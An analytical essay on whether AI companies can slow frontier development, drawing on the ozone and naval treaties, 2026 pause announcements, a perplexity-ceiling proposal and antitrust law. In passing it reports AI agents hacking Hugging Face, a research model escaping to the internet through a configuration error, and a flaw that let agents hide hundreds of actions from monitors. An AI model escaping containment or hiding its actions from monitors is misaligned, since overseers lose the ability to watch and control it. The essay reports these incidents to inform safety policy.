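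Like Ostrom's villagers, AI companies are few and know each other well. But the villagers expected their grandchildren to fish the same water, and the fishing changed little from year to year. AI companies can't count on sharing an industry for that long or on their work changing that slowly.

### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The damage harms every country, whoever releases the gas, much as overgrazing harms all the herdsmen who share a pasture. Yet in September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs within about twelve years. Countries later agreed to ban them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and the world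 has phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls.

The economist Scott Barrett explained this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). American officials had estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country joined, the benefits would be about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had reason to make the cuts alone.

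Other governments had less to gain, so the treaty changed their incentives. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, a restriction that hurt outsiders more as more countries joined. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. From 1990, rich members paid the extra costs that poorer members faced in complying, and China and India then joined. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought controls for years but began to support a worldwide limit in 1986. It expected American rules anyway, and it could sell the substitutes.

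Scientists could also detect cheating without entering a factory. After 2012, emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, began to rise although countries reported making almost none. Scientists measuring the air traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. A training run leaves no trace like this in the air, so anyone checking an AI agreement would need access to data centres or to the companies.

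### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to stop building battleships for ten years and to scrap many of those they had. They fixed the tonnage of their battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. This ended an expensive race, and the limits on battleships held for more than a decade.

The treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, but not how many a country could have. Navies therefore began competing to build more cruisers, nearly all of them built up to the 10,000-ton limit. A conference in Geneva failed to solve this problem in 1927, and one in London partly solved it in 1930.

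Many Japanese officers resented being held to a ratio of 3 when Britain and America each had 5. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, its military leaders also had more reason to want a fleet that could fight the American one. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave, as the treaty allowed, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size, and hid the work behind screens.

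The naval treaties had no inspectors, but they ended because Japan left openly, not because anyone cheated in secret. Japan had come to prefer a race to its assigned place, and the other members could punish it only by building more ships. The Montreal treaty made staying out expensive and paid countries that would otherwise have lost by joining. Its members could also sell a substitute for the chemicals it restricted, whereas Japan had no substitute for battleships.

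The comparison suggests that even if Beijing signed an AI agreement that kept China six to nine months behind for good, it would have much the same reason to leave as Japan had. Companies that accept a limit on one way of improving AI can also put their effort into another, as navies did with cruisers.

### From a June proposal to a presidential accord

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios. It loosely modelled the idea on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reported that a pause would require all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

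The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he wanted the companies to start designing tools for slowing down before the government got involved. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed. Critics said that the signers wanted rules to favour their own companies, were showing off their virtue or were naive about China. Another objection, which Sacks also makes, was that the signers could simply stop.

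Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because people could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that hacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

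Amodei thought the most feasible agreement with China was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expected it to be harder to agree on testing every model before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. Amodei had also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee. Altman, who like Musk and Hassabis had backed a slowdown, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

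President Trump refused to slow down, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. His administration calls all AI "super intelligence". On 3 December, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

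None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could still help with a later agreement that does, since auditors who already know a company would notice a violation sooner. With more than three weeks left before the deadline, it was too early to tell how independent the auditors would be.

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic had already produced results. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By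 this outside estimate, Anthropic was speeding up while asking for a slowdown, but no rule required it to respond.

thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in but says that neither has given them everything an employee can see, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Alanya's fishermen had no such difficulty, since a boat in the wrong place gives away nothing except that it is in the wrong place.

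### A ceiling on prediction

Limiting the pace of AI development requires a way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their models by how well they predict text they have not seen.

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next piece. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code. If its scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the middle column shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the actual next piece.

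| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Where OpenAI expects the next transformative abilities |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go past a set score until people are better able to understand and monitor AI, for instance through a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal is the closest of these to a conditional pledge, but he did not name a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

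Pachocki admits that developers use different test data and that the score doesn't translate directly into what a model can do. Microsoft's head of AI also objected that different companies' scores can't be compared directly, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A neutral evaluator might make the scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and correcting for differences in how models divide text into pieces.

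The trouble with cruisers is harder to solve. The score measures pretraining and misses most of what a model gains afterwards, when it practises tasks and learns to reason at length. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, and a ceiling set just below GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed the company. Pachocki would combine the score with other measurements, and the limit would depend on those at least as much as on the score.

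OpenAI did give something up by publishing its scores, since rivals can now see how far its pretraining has come. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of openness can make a race more dangerous without an accompanying agreement.

### Pauses that the companies confirm

While these proposals circulated, two companies did stop some of their work. All the pauses in this table come from the companies' own statements.

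| Company | When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

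Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. OpenAI announced the first two pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the tighter security caused significant costs and delays. The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

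The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then assigned teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that many other companies use, and OpenAI repaired its own systems before ending the pause.

OpenAI therefore paused mostly to fix problems, not to slow its overall development of AI. Siddiqui reports that the company was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. Pausing training can free chips to serve existing customers, so OpenAI had another reason to welcome a break. Still, no law or agreement required it to stop, and it has since said that the September pause hurt it competitively.

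When OpenAI delayed Astra's release in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that it was the first frontier company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own, broader promise to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

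Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced any comparable pause in training.

### Six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then. He said no incident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

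Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

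Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on how to make later models more capable. The wait would matter more as AI speeds up. At today's pace it would add 14 days to 100, but if a generation of models took only two weeks to build, it would halve the speed. Suppose that each generation helps to build the next in 20% less time, so that they take 100, 80, 64 days and so on. Without the wait, any number of generations could be built in less than 500 days, whereas the wait would limit them to 26 a year.

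Some people take the delay as real restraint. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved away from making its models more capable. Their reassignment is better evidence of restraint than the delay, because Anthropic loses their other work for as long as the reassignment lasts. Outsiders can't easily judge the delay because they never saw the original schedule. If the model was going to be late anyway, Anthropic could call the delay a safety measure without giving anything up. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the delay was real restraint if Anthropic let them see its plans and publish what they found.

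Others suspect that Amodei's company is protecting its position. This is more plausible for the laws he proposed in the same essay than for the delay. He wants compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, and regulators who can block a model's training if its safeguards have not kept up with its abilities. Large companies can afford these requirements more easily than small ones. A delay gives followers time to catch up, and so would a common ceiling like Pachocki's, because the leaders would reach it first. The industry-wide freeze that Bellamy warned about would protect the leaders best, but Amodei opposes a halt.

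A third suspicion is that the announcement was publicity. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and this was Amodei's first major essay since then. The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it appeared, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Anthropic had been asking for a way to slow down since June, and Amodei had made much the same case in September. Anthropic may have profited from the timing without having made the announcement for that reason.

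Six weeks may also be too short to matter. If the nearest rival is three months behind, Anthropic has given up almost half its lead. Against Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind, it has given up between an eighth and a quarter. But the delay is small compared with the acceleration that worries Amodei, if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. A year at the new pace would then bring as much progress as two at the old one. Even if everything at the company stopped for six weeks, that year would still bring about 21 months of progress at the old pace, instead of 24.

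OpenAI responded within hours but did not announce a delay of its own. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers would raise these limits as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also wanted companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. By 5 December, no rival appeared to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

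### Can a company slow down alone?

In 2026, OpenAI stopped important work at least twice and Anthropic once, and both remained among the leaders. This counts against the claim that no company can slow down alone, which is how people often shorten the July statement's warning about competitive pressure.

Investors did not punish Anthropic either, at least on the day, when its shares rose. They may have thought that six weeks would make little difference, or that better security made an expensive accident less likely. Some may have bought the shares for other reasons, and the price of a company that listed eleven days earlier can move a great deal on little news. The rise is therefore weak evidence that caution raises a company's share price, but better evidence against the fear that investors will abandon any company that slows down for a few weeks.

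If investors do reward short delays, Anthropic sacrificed less than Amodei suggests, and its rivals have less excuse for not following. The companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma over delays this short.

Customers and researchers could be less patient. Google had just released a strong model and was gaining users, so people who wanted something newer than Claude had an alternative. Anthropic will not know how much the delay hurt it until its next model comes out, probably well into 2027. A year's delay could do far more than eight times as much harm as a six-week delay, because a lab that is six weeks late can still be level with its rivals, while one that is a year late might have lost its best staff.

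Nor did any of these pauses visibly slow the field, which is what the signers of the July statement cared about.

### What rivals may not agree

The companies could agree on a longer delay, but American law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to produce less, and a joint promise to hold back better products closely resembles such an agreement.

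Good intentions are not much of a defence under US antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether the buildings would have been safer. It held that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that companies that thought competition was dangerous should take their case there.

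There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of having conspired since 1953 to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their cooperation as joint research for the public good, but the government alleged that they had agreed not to get ahead of one another in fitting cleaner equipment. They settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI companies to go slowly could likewise end up slowing any expensive work, including work on safety.

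Even publicly inviting a rival to cooperate can cause legal trouble. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces competition law, acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that he would stop a price war if his rival did. An AI executive who announced that he would pause if two named competitors did too would be making the kind of conditional pledge that works best in a stag hunt, but he might also be sued. Safety is a better motive than higher prices, but the engineers' case suggests that a court might not accept it as a defense.

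Encouragement from the White House would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could have given them immunity. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, but a favourable answer does not stop private lawsuits. Four consumers have already brought one over an alleged deal to slow AI.

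Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety, and he is right. Each company can publish its scores or delay a model on its own. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds them all, but they can't safely promise each other to delay their models.
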